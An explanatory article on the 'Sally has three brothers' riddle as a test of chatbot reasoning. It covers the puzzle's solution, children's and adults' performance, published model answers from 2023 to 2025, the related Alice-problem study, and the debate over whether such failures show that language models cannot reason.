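# The "Sally has three brothers" riddle as a test of chatbot reasoning

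## What does the riddle ask, and why is the answer one?

The Sally riddle is usually worded "Sally (a girl) has 3 brothers. Each brother has 2 sisters", and the solver has to say how many sisters Sally has. The answer is one. The riddle became a popular informal test of chatbots in 2023 because most chatbots then got it wrong, and people shared the wrong answers online as proof that chatbots cannot reason. Whether the answers prove that depends partly on what solving the riddle requires and on how well people do with similar questions.

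A chatbot writes its answers with a large language model (language model for short), a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The user gives the model some text, called a prompt, and the model responds by producing likely text, one piece at a time. Small changes to a prompt can change the answer. One common change is to ask the model to write out its working before it answers, for instance by adding "Let's think step by step" after the riddle. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting, or, more plainly, step-by-step prompting. The idea is that the written working becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its final answer. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested models on a related problem about a girl called Alice. One of their prompts allowed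 the model to output only the final number, while another encouraged it to think carefully first.

### The solution

The simplest way to solve the riddle is to write down the family. Call the three boys Tom, Ben and Max. Each of them has two sisters, and Sally must be one of the two, since she is a girl and they are her brothers. Call the other girl Emma. That makes five children:

- Sally, whose brothers are Tom, Ben and Max and whose only sister is Emma
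- Emma, whose brothers are Tom, Ben and Max and whose only sister is Sally
- Tom, Ben and Max, each of whom has the sisters Sally and Emma

Both statements in the riddle are true of this family, and they would not both be true with any other number of girls. Tom would have three sisters if there were a third girl, and only one if Emma were not in the family.

The same argument works for any numbers. If each brother has k sisters, the family has k girls, because a boy's sisters are all the girls in his family. Sally is one of those girls, so she has k − 1 sisters. The number of brothers doesn't affect the answer as long as there is at least one. With no brothers, the statement about their sisters would be true for any number of girls.

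In a second example, Sally has five brothers, and each brother has four sisters. The family has four girls, including Sally, so she has three sisters. She would still have three sisters if the family had only one boy.

A solver therefore has to see that the brothers share the same sisters and that Sally is one of those sisters. Tom's two sisters are also Ben's two sisters, so mentioning another brother adds no girls. Someone who misses the sharing will multiply three brothers by two sisters and get six. Someone who sees the sharing but forgets to subtract Sally will answer two. Someone who multiplies and then subtracts Sally will get five. In the second example, the corresponding wrong answers would be twenty, four and nineteen. A wrong answer is therefore often a clue to which step the solver missed.

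The only arithmetic the riddle requires is subtracting one. It is awkward because it describes the family from the brothers' point of view and then asks about it from Sally's. It also puts two small numbers next to each other, as school multiplication exercises usually do.

### The half-sibling objection

The solution assumes that all the children have the same two parents. Nezhurina and colleagues state this assumption for the Alice problem, but the Sally riddle does not include it. Some readers have objected that the riddle therefore has no single answer, because people often call a half-brother a brother.

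They have a point, as one family shows. Joan and her first husband, Mark, have three sons and a daughter, Ruth. Joan later has Sally with Peter. If half-siblings count, each boy has two sisters, Ruth and Sally, and Sally has three brothers and one sister. If Peter already had a daughter, Clara, from an earlier marriage, she would be Sally's half-sister but share no parent with the boys. Each boy would still have two sisters, but Sally would now have two as well. If Peter had brought five daughters, Sally would have six sisters, and everything the riddle states would still be true.

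Half-siblings can also make the answer smaller. If Ruth is Mark's daughter by another woman and Sally is Peter's only child, Ruth is a half-sister to the boys but isn't related to Sally. Each boy then has two sisters, and Sally has none. If half-siblings count, the answer can be any whole number from zero up.

Why, then, insist on one? Mostly because of how people read word problems. A solver fills in the normal case unless the problem gives a reason not to. Asked how many legs three dogs have, nobody replies that it depends on whether any of the dogs has had an accident. The riddle also asks for a number. On the half-sibling reading it has no single answer, and on the ordinary reading it has exactly one, which is a good reason to think that the ordinary reading is the intended one. (Anyone who wants to close the gap can add that all the children have the same mother and father.)

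The half-sibling objection also does little to justify a wrong answer. A solver who had half-siblings in mind would say that the riddle does not give enough information, or would describe a family for which the answer is some other number. Peter's five daughters do not support an answer of "six" given alone or with the working "three times two".

### How children do

Most adults find the solution obvious once they see it, but children do not, and they keep having trouble with this kind of question for surprisingly long.

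In the 1920s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied an item from the Binet-Simon scale, an early intelligence test. The examiner reads out an absurd sentence, "I have three brothers, Paul, Ernest and myself", and asks the child what is silly about it. Children generally could not say until they were ten or eleven. Piaget questioned them to find out why, and two of the confusions he described closely match the two steps of the Sally riddle.

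Some children left the speaker out of the count. A boy of nine and a half told the examiner, "You, you're not a brother." Some also left themselves out when Piaget's team asked about their own families. One eight-year-old said that he had a brother but that his brother had none. He laughed and worked out that his brother's brother was "Me" only after the examiner asked whether he was not a brother himself. Piaget argued that these children took "brother" to mean something like a kind of boy, and had not yet grasped that a boy's brother also has him as a brother.

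Other children failed to see that siblings share their siblings. They gave each brother in the sentence his own set of brothers, and counted four or even five boys in a family of three. One ten-year-old, after correctly giving two sisters to each of two people in the sisters' version, complained: "It is silly that they should not all have the same sister." The same mistake turns two girls into six in the Sally riddle, though the children made it by adding siblings for each person in turn rather than by multiplying.

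Piaget then put a fixed list of questions to about 240 children aged four to twelve. A child passed a question only by getting every part right, and Piaget counted an age group as passing when at least three quarters of its members did.

| Question | Age at which three quarters passed |
|---|---|
| How many brothers and sisters are there in your family? | 6 |
| A family has three brothers, Auguste, Alfred and Raymond. How many brothers has each? | 8 |
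| How many brothers and sisters do you have, and how many does each of them have? | 10 |
| Ernest has three brothers, Paul, Henry and Charles. How many brothers has each of those three? | 10 |
| How many brothers are there in Ernest's family? | 10 |

On the question about the child's own brothers and sisters, 19% of four- and five-year-olds passed, as did 24% of six- and seven-year-olds, 55% of eight- and nine-year-olds, 87% of ten- and eleven-year-olds, and all of the twelve-year-olds. The gap between the first and third rows shows that a six-year-old can usually count the children at home but needs about four more years to reliably describe the same family from a brother's or sister's point of view.

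The question about Ernest is the most similar to the Sally riddle. It describes a family from Ernest's point of view and asks about it from Paul's, so the child has to remember to count Ernest, whereas the solver of the Sally riddle has to remember to leave Sally out. This similarity suggests that many children under ten would get the Sally riddle wrong, but that is an inference, since Piaget did not use the riddle itself.

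These are also old figures from small groups. The 240 children were spread over nine years of age, with fewer than thirty on average for each year, and only about 180 had any brothers or sisters to be asked about. Piaget conceded that he had too few children for some of the statistics he had planned. He also thought that much of the difficulty came from the words, and that children who struggled with the Binet-Simon sentence would make no mistakes if they could act out the family.

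### How adults do

There is less evidence about adults, and nobody appears to have published what share of them answer the Sally riddle correctly. Researchers who use such problems tend to assume that people can solve them. Nezhurina and colleagues, for example, call the Alice problem "easily solvable by humans", which is very likely true but is a judgement rather than a measurement.

*Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Williams and Huckle, 2024) comes closest to measuring how well people answer the riddle. It contains thirty questions that Williams and Huckle thought an average adult would find easy, and number 21 is the Sally riddle in its exact common wording. Fourteen people took the quiz and averaged 86%, but that average doesn't show how many of them got the Sally riddle right. They lost the equivalent of about 59 of 420 answers, so the average could have been the same whether all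 fourteen missed the riddle or none did.

Two other tests give a rough idea of how well adults answer short questions that contain a catch. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of more than 200 questions, some of them trick questions. For *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering*, Peinl and Wirth (2023) tested 87 students and university staff, with a median age of 23, each of whom answered part of a set of 110 questions. Peinl and Wirth expected a score of around 90%, but the group scored 70.1%.

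Only 26% of the participants noticed that an electric train produces no smoke, and only 5% noticed that a car with a top speed of 120 km/h cannot accelerate to 200. Yet only a quarter fell for a similar question, which asked how long bamboo that grows to at most 20 metres takes to reach 30. Peinl and Wirth were surprised to find that people's wrong answers were often the same as, or very close to, those of the language models. All the participants were answering in a second language, and some questions relied on knowledge that young people may lack, so 70% is probably low for adults in general. Even so, the result counts against the idea that people always solve simple questions when they are able to.

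### The age of the shepherd

The tempting wrong answer to the Sally riddle is six, from multiplying three by two. People have a well-documented habit of doing such calculations without asking whether they make sense. The best-known demonstration is an unanswerable question, which says that "there are 125 sheep and 5 dogs in a flock" and asks for the shepherd's age. The American mathematics educator Robert Kaplinsky put it to 32 eighth-grade pupils, who would have been about thirteen or fourteen, and reported the results in *How Old Is The Shepherd Problem?* (2013).

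Three quarters of the pupils gave a number. Twelve divided 125 by 5 and got 25 as the shepherd's age. Two added the animals and got 130, two subtracted and got 120, and another four tried to divide but could not finish the calculation. One pupil explained choosing division by saying that the question did not contain the words "sum", "difference" or "product". Nobody multiplied, perhaps because 625 is an absurd age for a shepherd and 25 is a plausible one. If so, some of the pupils were checking whether the result made sense but not whether the method did.

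The result extends beyond one classroom. Katherine Merseth had also reported, in a 1993 essay, that three out of four schoolchildren answer with a number. Kaplinsky traces the question to that essay and to research that Kurt Reusser presented in 1986.

A reader suggested to Kaplinsky that many pupils could tell the question was nonsense but did not feel free to say so to an adult who was waiting for an answer, and he found this persuasive. One pupil did say that there was not enough information, seemed uncomfortable with that conclusion, and then guessed 90. So the 75% reflects both a failure to think about the question and a reluctance to challenge the person asking it. The Sally riddle has a proper answer, so a solver can answer it correctly without challenging anyone. But it is tempting to calculate with the 3 and 2, much as it is with 125 and 5, and a solver who multiplies them gets six.

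## How did the riddle spread, and what did the models answer?

The riddle reached a wide audience in September 2023, when LLMonitor, a maker of monitoring software for AI applications, published dozens of language models' answers to it. The riddle was one of 20 questions in LLMonitor's test. Its web page (the LLMonitor table) listed each model's answer in a separate row, below a note that the correct answer is 1.

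A post about the test appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, on 9 September. Hacker News Recap's *Asking 60 LLMs a set of 20 questions* (2023), a podcast episode named after the post, listed the post among the site's top ten that day. The tester later added a sign-up form to the table, explaining that the page had become popular.

Four days after the Hacker News post, Rob Corbidge brought the riddle to the publishing trade in *How to flummox generative AI*, an article on Glide Publishing Platform's blog. He called the table "a new piece of research" and wrote that Vince Vatter, a mathematician at the University of Florida, had "shared some findings". Corbidge did not name LLMonitor, but the answers he quoted are the ones in its table, including "erm, I think she has 2 sisters" from a small model called Dolly. A reader could easily conclude that Vatter ran the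 test, but nothing in the article shows that he did, and he may only have passed on a link.

Corbidge also described a thread on X in which several people had asked GPT-4 the riddle in ChatGPT and got the right answer. So the claim that chatbots could not solve the riddle was spreading at the same time as evidence that one of them could.

It is unclear who first put the riddle to a chatbot. One Hacker News commenter wrote "I tend to include" a sentence saying that all the siblings have the same two parents, which suggests that some people were already using questions of this kind. The riddle may well have circulated on Reddit or elsewhere before September 2023, but the comment doesn't show when it first appeared. A larger version of Dolly generated an answer that described the riddle as "a pretty common interview question for data analysts", but the same answer gave the family three parents,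 so it isn't evidence of the riddle's earlier use.

### The LLMonitor table

The table has 58 rows, and not one of the models answered "one". Sorting the rows by the final answer gives these totals:

| Final answer | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Six | 24 |
| Three | 10 |
| Two | 6 |
| Zero | 2 |
| Twelve | 2 |
| Five, seven, ten and eighteen | 1 each |
| Contradictory answers | 3 |
| No answer | 7 |

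Most of the models that answered six and showed any working multiplied three brothers by two sisters. Google's PaLM 2 Bison and the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models each did so in a single line. Claude v1.2, an early version of Anthropic's chatbot, also answered six but gave a longer explanation. It said that the brothers had six sisters between them, and that all six must be Sally's sisters too.

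Two other versions of Claude also began with six girls and then tried to account for Sally. Claude v1 subtracted her and answered five. Claude v2 added her, writing "6 + Sally = 7 sisters". Both counted the same two girls three times. This was Claude v1's only mistake, since it correctly excluded Sally, but Claude v2 also counted Sally as her own sister.

GPT-4 was the strongest model in the table, and its whole answer was "Sally has 2 sisters." It may have counted Sally as her own sister or copied the last number in the riddle, but it showed no working, so there is no way to tell which. Another model that answered two, from Cohere, showed its working, but the working mentions both six sisters and two and is incoherent.

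Claude Instant, a smaller and faster version of Claude, answered zero because the riddle "provides no information about Sally having any sisters herself". It treated the brothers' sisters as unrelated to Sally. The other answer of zero came with no explanation.

The answers of three are harder to explain. GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, correctly stated that Sally is one of each brother's sisters, but then concluded, "Therefore, Sally has 3 sisters." It may have counted one sister for each brother. Airoboros wrote that three times two is three, and Pythia-Chat-Base calculated that Sally had six brothers and halved that number. Falcon's larger model multiplied twice and got eighteen sisters. The answer of ten came from a model that calculated six sisters, then wrote a new question about how many people were in the family and answered that instead.

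These totals describe a single run of each model, and the 58 rows are far from independent. Six are for Luminous models from the German company Aleph Alpha, four are for Claude models, and two are for versions of GPT-3.5 that gave the same answer word for word. Many of the smaller models were adaptations of Meta's Llama models. The table is good evidence that the riddle was hard for 2023 models when asked in this way, but the share answering six would change if different models were chosen.

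### Traces of school maths

In six of the answers, the model writes a calculation such as 3*2=6 inside double angle brackets and then repeats the result. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021, uses the same notation. Its worked solutions mark each calculation this way so that a calculator can do the arithmetic, and they put the final answer after four hash marks. Pythia-Chat-Base ended its answer the same way, with four hash marks and a 3.

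The most likely explanation is that these models had trained on GSM8K solutions or on text in the same format. Results from Aleph Alpha's Luminous models support this. The company offered each of the three sizes in a plain version and a "Control" version with extra training in following instructions. All three Control versions used the brackets and none of the plain versions did, so the brackets probably came from the extra training. The Control versions also ended their answers with stock phrases such as "6 is my solution to the problem."

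The table is only weak evidence that maths exercises taught the models to multiply whenever they saw two small numbers, because 20 of the 24 models that answered six did not use the bracket notation. Those 20 may have trained on similar exercises without picking up the notation, but there is no way to tell from their answers alone.

### Asking for the working

LLMonitor published a second table, for which the tester added "Let's think step by step" to the end of the riddle. Two models now answered "one", after answering "two" the first time. They were GPT-4 and ReMM SLERP 13B, a little-known model that hobbyists had made by merging others.

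GPT-4 and ReMM would both get full credit if marked only on their final answer, one sister, but only GPT-4's working was correct. GPT-4 counted two girls in the family, including Sally, and concluded that she had one sister. ReMM counted two separate sisters for each brother, making six. It then wrote that Sally "must be one of those 6 sisters" and concluded that she had one sister. Six girls including Sally would leave her with five sisters, so ReMM's answer contradicts its own working.

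The added sentence did little to help the other models. About 28 now answered six, a few more than before, including GPT-3.5. It wrote that Sally's brothers have "herself and one other sister", which is enough to solve the riddle, but then multiplied by three. Claude v2 also gave each brother Sally and one additional sister, but counted a different additional sister for each brother and ended up with four. One of the Jurassic models, from the Israeli company AI21, kept doubling until Sally had 24 sisters. Two of the Llama 2 models left the problem to the user, one of them with the question "Can you tell me what we can infer from this information?"

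### Why Hacker News users got a different answer

Several people on Hacker News objected that GPT-4 could solve the riddle without any such help. One posted four answers from ChatGPT, each from a new chat, and said they were not cherry-picked. All four were right, and the user reported never getting a wrong one. Others in the discussion got the wrong answer "two", and in one case the chatbot corrected itself after the user replied "nope".

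Another user got a Llama model to drop its answer of six by pointing out that Sally is a sister to her brothers. The model then agreed that she had "only one sister - herself". The user accepted this answer, which gives the right number but wrongly counts Sally as her own sister.

GPT-4's single wrong answer in the table and the string of right ones in ChatGPT are compatible, because of how a chatbot chooses its words. At each step the language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At a temperature of one, the software picks each piece as often as its probability suggests. At lower temperatures it favours the likelier pieces, and at zero it always takes the likeliest. (For a temperature T above zero, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so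 that they add up to one.)

When two answers are nearly tied in probability, a trivial difference in set-up can make a model look either completely reliable or completely incapable. Suppose that after the words "Sally has", a model gives "1", the correct answer, a probability of 55% and "2" a probability of 45%. It will answer correctly in 55% of chats at a temperature of one, about 60% at one half, and 100% at zero. If a small change in the prompt reverses the two probabilities, the same model will be wrong every time at a temperature of zero.

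Chance may also have affected which answers users saw. If GPT-4 answered the riddle correctly 80% of the time, a single test would still produce a wrong answer one time in five, and a user who tried four times would see four right answers about 41% of the time. If it were right only 50% of the time, that user would see four right answers about 6% of the time. The posted chats therefore suggest that GPT-4 in ChatGPT was right more often than not, though users who got interesting results were probably more likely to post them.

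The two groups also used GPT-4 in slightly different ways. According to Best of AI's *Asking 60 LLMs a set of 20 questions*, an online summary of the tester's account, the tester reached the models through programming interfaces, including OpenAI's. The ChatGPT app adds its own instructions before the user's question and may have been running a different version of GPT-4. Longer written reasoning is a less likely explanation for the four posted chats. All four gave the number before the reasons, so the reasons could not have helped the model find it.

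The test's set-up may also have made some of the weaker models' answers worse. One Hacker News user ran the smallest Code Llama model at home and got much better answers to the test's questions than LLMonitor had published. The tester then checked the script and found that it put a hash sign in front of every prompt for ten programming models, in the hope that they would do better if the question looked like a comment in a program. Best of AI also lists better "stop sequences", which tell the software when an answer is over, among the tester's planned improvements. StarCoderChat's row shows the need for them, because the model answered twelve, then invented further questions from the user, including one about bass guitars, and started answering those.

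A misplaced hash sign might explain a blank row or a bare number in the table, but not the most common answer, which the chat models of Google, Anthropic and Meta all reached by multiplying three by two.

### Williams and Huckle's test

The riddle entered the research literature in May 2024, when Williams and Huckle included it as number 21 of their thirty easy questions. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Meta between 14 and 28 April 2024, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it. They marked the answers themselves without knowing which model had written them. A correct answer earned 100% if the working was sound and 60% if it was faulty, while a response containing a wrong answer earned at most 40%. Under this scheme, ReMM's answer of "one", which was correct by luck, would have lost marks.

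In a second round, the models could first ask clarifying questions, which the researchers answered. The average scores on the thirty questions were as follows:

| Model | First round | After clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30% | 32% |
| Mistral Large | 28% | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 47% |
| Mistral 8x22B | 20% | 38% |
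| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16% | 17% |

Even the best model scored far below the human average of 86%. The same models did very well on standard tests such as GSM8K, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 92% and Claude 3 Opus 95%.

The gap between people and models is partly due to how Williams and Huckle chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least one of the models got it wrong, and they had no matching rule for questions that people got wrong. Because the questions were picked for being hard for models, the scores are weak evidence of how models do on easy questions in general. The scores are also imprecise because there were only thirty questions. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 Turbo runs from 23% to 55% and overlaps with that of the lowest-scoring model.

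Many of the questions are also unlike the Sally riddle. Some are famous puzzles with the difficulty removed, such as how to find the fastest of six horses when nothing prevents racing them all together. Models often got these wrong because they solved the famous version instead. Some of the improvement in the second round may have come from hints in the answers to the models' clarifying questions. When GPT-4 Turbo asked whether the track had room for all six horses, for example, the researchers said yes.

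For the Sally riddle itself, the paper prints only GPT-4 Turbo's answer, which was again two. This time the answer included an explanation that each brother's two sisters are "Sally and another sister, making a total of 3 girls in the family." The model identified both girls correctly but then counted three. This is a different and much smaller mistake than the multiplication that was most common in the LLMonitor table.

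GPT-4 Turbo gave this answer at a temperature of zero. Williams and Huckle found that the answers of all the models they tested varied between runs even at that setting, which should produce the same answer every time. The differences were larger when the runs were days apart. They suspected that stored answers and unannounced updates partly caused the variation. The answer they printed is therefore one sample of what the model might have said, as is each row of the LLMonitor table.

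*Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (Lingo, Arroyo and Chhajer, 2024) tested six newer models on the riddle, along with other questions meant to expose the weaknesses of language models. It compared the plain questions with a long prompt that told the model to read every statement literally and list the people and relationships involved before solving anything. Across the whole set, the long prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 66% and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 113%. The early reasoning model o1-preview, trained to write out long working before it answers, was already doing well and gained only a little. By May 2025 the riddle had reached television news. Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI’s GPT-4 chatbot* (2025) reported that Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, had given GPT-4 the riddle during an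 interview with the American broadcaster CBS and admitted that he tends to believe what the chatbot tells him.

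## What did the wrong answers show about the models?

Many people who shared the wrong answers concluded that language models cannot reason. Some specialists say the same. In Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here’s Why*, an article that uses simple puzzles to make the point, the data science ethicist Merve Hickok says that the AI "does not have reasoning capabilities". Written out in steps, the argument from the Sally riddle is:

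1. The riddle needs only elementary reasoning.
2. Anything that can reason would solve it.
3. Language models did not solve it.
4. Therefore, language models cannot reason.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, so the argument is only as good as they are.

### Testing the premises

The riddle needs only elementary reasoning, since a solver who lists the five children can see the answer. But a wrong answer isn't always a failure of reasoning. The solver might have misread a number or not known what a word means, and we often can't tell the cause from the answer alone.

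Something that can reason may still get the riddle wrong. Many children under ten would probably fail it, though they can reason. Adults also get simple questions wrong, as Peinl and Wirth's participants did. When Business Today covered Geoffrey Hinton's interview, it gave the riddle's correct answer as "one, Sally herself". The number is right, but the explanation is wrong because Sally is not her own sister. This mistake doesn't show that the writer cannot reason.

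A more defensible premise is that anything that can reason would usually solve the riddle. Repeated failure would then be evidence against reasoning, though not proof. But this premise is based on experience with people, whose abilities tend to be correlated. An adult who can write a working computer program can almost certainly solve the riddle, but the same may not be true of a language model.

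In *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations* (2025), the NeuroAI Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, put the riddle to a voice version of GPT-4o. The model answered "two" but then gave the right answer in its explanation, saying that Sally was one of the brothers' two sisters, so there must be one more. The lab called this "very concerning" and wrote of "big dissociations between capabilities that normally are associated in humans". If models can have one such capability without the other, failing an easy question is weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than it would be about a person's.

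The statement that language models did not solve the riddle can mean three things. The first is that a model answered wrongly once, which the LLMonitor table shows for most of its 58 models. The second is that a model could not solve the riddle at all. This is false of GPT-4, which solved it with correct working when the tester asked for step-by-step reasoning. The third is that no language model can solve it. A list of answers from one year's models could not establish that, because it would take an argument about how all language models work.

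Hinton treated a wrong answer as a surprising lapse in a system that can reason, not as support for the viral conclusion. The interviewer in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* says he thinks these models reason just as people do. When GPT-4 failed the riddle in May 2025, Hinton said, "It surprises me it still screws up on that."

Reasoning unreliably is very different from being unable to reason. Someone who gets half of their long divisions right can do long division, just not well. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, draws a similar distinction between models that fail a task outright and models that seem to manage it but do so unstably. Telling the two apart takes many trials of the same question and of variants with the same logic, which researchers have run on a problem closely related to the Sally riddle.

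### The Alice problem

Nezhurina and colleagues, who work mainly at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany and the non-profit AI lab LAION, first posted their study of the Alice problem in June 2024. In the problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the solver has to say how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

The Alice problem reverses the Sally riddle. It states how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has, so the solver adds one instead of subtracting one.

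The researchers used four variants, with the children in this order:

| What the problem says Alice has | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

The researchers tested each variant with several kinds of prompt. The standard prompt asked only for the answer in a fixed format. The "thinking" prompt also encouraged the model to think carefully, and a second version added the words "step by step". For comparison, a restricted prompt allowed nothing but the final number. They ran every combination of model, variant and prompt at least 30 times and calculated the correct response rate, the share of trials the model answered correctly.

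Only three models had average rates above 0.4 across the four variants and the prompts that allowed working:

| Model | Average correct response rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.589 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.507 |
| GPT-4 | 0.480 |

These were among the strongest models available in mid-2024, and the figures are now out of date. Most of the other models scored far lower. Cohere's Command R+ and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B solved none of the variants.

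The most important result, which the averages don't show, is that GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. The researchers ran each variant 60 times per prompt, so luck cannot explain the gap. A model that was right half the time would get five or fewer right in only about one of every 200 billion sets of 60 runs. The gap appeared with every prompt.

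When Alice had four sisters and one brother, the most common wrong answer was four. The models repeated the number of Alice's sisters and didn't count Alice herself. Asking many times and taking the most common answer would therefore not have helped. GPT-4 was consistently wrong on that variant, and the researchers could see its unreliability only by comparing variants.

It is harder to say what caused the errors, because the variants differ both in their numbers and in whether the brothers or the sisters come first. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their variants were not diverse enough. They also tried changes that should not matter to a solver who understands the problem. Adding 60 to every number changed the scores but left large gaps between variants. Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised the average scores, although "she" had already made that clear.

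The models' explanations were often confident and wrong. Helmholtz's *AI study reveals dramatic LLMs reasoning breakdown* (2024), a republished press release about the study, quotes a model that was told Alice had four brothers and one sister. The model called the problem "a classic lateral thinking puzzle", said that Alice's sister was Alice herself, and concluded that each brother had one sister.

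When GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus got the answer right, their working was usually right as well. Weaker models sometimes reached the right number through a chain of mistakes, but the researchers checked for such cases by hand and did not count them as correct. The better scores therefore suggest that the strongest models could sometimes work the problem out rather than guess luckily, though they often failed to.

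### What the control questions rule out

A model might fail the Alice problem because it misreads the numbers, doesn't understand family words or cannot add. To check, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of Alice's family and changed only the question:

- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)
- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)

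Even models that were almost always wrong on the original problem mostly solved these control questions, and the large gaps in accuracy between variants mostly disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them and work out that Alice was a girl.

The question about the total number of girls is the most informative, because it has the same answer as the Alice problem. Suppose Alice has four sisters and one brother. A model that gives five as the number of girls, but four as the number of sisters Alice's brother has, has added correctly but missed that a boy's sisters are all the girls in his family. The younger children Piaget studied also had trouble switching from one sibling's point of view to another's.

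The question about the sister's brothers is a weaker check. It also changes the point of view, but the answer is the number of brothers already given in the problem. A model that always repeats the number given for the sex asked about would get it right without understanding the family. Doing the same on the Alice problem would produce the most common wrong answer.

The models failed at a step of reasoning. Misread numbers or unfamiliar words are unlikely to explain the wrong answers, since the models handled the same words and numbers in the controls. It is also hard to argue that the models couldn't reason at all, because counting Alice among the girls takes a small inference. The problem never calls her a girl, so the solver has to infer it from "she".

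The researchers also wrote a much harder version about cousins. In one variant, Alice has one brother and one sister. Her mother's sister has no children but has six nephews and nieces. Three of them are Alice and her siblings, so the other three are cousins. Her father's brother has two sons, and he also has five nephews and nieces. Three of those five are again Alice and her siblings, which leaves two cousins, and his sons bring the total on that side to four. Alice and her sister therefore each have seven cousins.

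GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus all averaged below 0.2 on this version, though in rare cases a model gave fully correct working. These results support the viral argument less strongly than those on the original problem, since many adults would need time and paper to solve this version.

### How the press reported the study

The paper's June 2024 title began *Alice in Wonderland* and included the phrase "Complete Reasoning Breakdown". The press picked up the study within days. Mind Matters' *Researchers* (2024) quotes a 9 June report from the technology site Futurism, headlined "This Simple Logic Question Stumps Even the Most Advanced AI". Two days later, Law360's *Even newest AIs struggle with simple reasoning question, researchers say* (2024) told lawyers that the paper suggested the models' abilities were "overblown". *Reasoning Fail*, from the German technology site heise online, went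 further, saying researchers had "once again proven that current AI models are simply not good at logical thinking".

The researchers' own view was more qualified. They suggested in the 2024 paper that reasoning abilities are "latently present in those models", a passage that The Decoder's *Even the most capable LLMs fail at simple logic task* quotes despite its similar headline. They argued that a model could not produce a correct answer with fully correct working by accident, and that the models had the ability but lacked proper control over it. The press release of 23 July 2024 also mentions this latent ability. heise did not mention it, but did report that GPT-4 and Claude 3 sometimes answered correctly.

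The argument about accidents is good but incomplete, because a model could also produce correct working by adapting a solution to a similar puzzle in its training text. That would be neither an accident nor clear evidence of reasoning.

The dramatic version of the story came from the researchers, not from journalists. The paper's title included the phrase "Complete Reasoning Breakdown", and the June abstract called the breakdown "dramatic" without mentioning any latent ability. The press release began by saying that even the best models "fail dramatically" at simple logical questions. A reporter who read only the title and abstract could reasonably have concluded that the models could not reason.

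Some news reports changed the details. The Decoder wrote that only GPT-4o did better than chance, apparently treating 50% as the chance level. But the answer can be any whole number, and a model guessing at random among the numbers up to ten would be right about one time in ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did far better than that. Futurism reported that models "became indignant" when told they were wrong, but the researchers found that in most cases models eagerly agreed to check their work and then failed to find the mistake.

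The study appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026 under a new title, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, which is closer to what the experiment measured. Generalization means applying what one has learned to new cases, and a model that solves one variant of the riddle but fails another with the same logic has generalized badly.

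In the journal version, the researchers still describe a "severe function breakdown", and they extend the criticism to later models, including ones trained to reason at length. But they also report that larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus sometimes reasoned fully correctly, an ability they call "fragile". The best-known study of this kind of failure therefore does not support the claim that language models cannot reason.

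### Do such failures count against reasoning?

Some researchers still think failures like these show more than unreliability. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, starts from common definitions of reasoning as thinking logically and systematically. A language model's training rewards it for matching the text it has seen, and nothing in that training requires its predictions to be logical. Højer concludes that when a model's output looks logical, the model is reproducing regularities in its training text.

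Højer proposes a way to measure how far a model is from being systematic. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns after a prompt with those it assigns after the prompt is changed in a way that preserves its logic. The distance between the two sets of probabilities runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. The model is stable if no such change produces a distance greater than some small number ε.

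The Alice variants do not quite fit this definition, because changing the number of sisters changes the right answer. It is fairer to compare a model's chances of answering each variant correctly. For GPT-4, those chances differed by nearly 1, the maximum.

People are not perfectly stable either. Højer's idea that a rational decision-maker should ignore irrelevant changes comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who became famous partly for showing that people do not ignore them. If reasoning required perfect stability, people would not qualify as reasoners. A lower standard would need a threshold, and Højer does not set one.

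Højer also writes that such measurements would only show how stable a model's predictions are. On this view, even a model that solved every variant would not be reasoning. Højer's argument rests mostly on an account of how models work, and the failures mainly illustrate that account. The account is incomplete, since Højer grants that nobody knows whether language models can in principle enforce logical structure.

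Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, take nearly the opposite view. In their *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they argue that current AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quotes their central point about evidence: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." They think we should judge machines' intelligence from behaviour, as we judge one another's. They also point out that people have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently.

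By that standard, a wrong answer to the Sally riddle is weak evidence against a model, and good performance on many harder tasks can outweigh it. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the riddle as decisive, but a weaker one to the Alice study, which found a pattern of failure across hundreds of trials.

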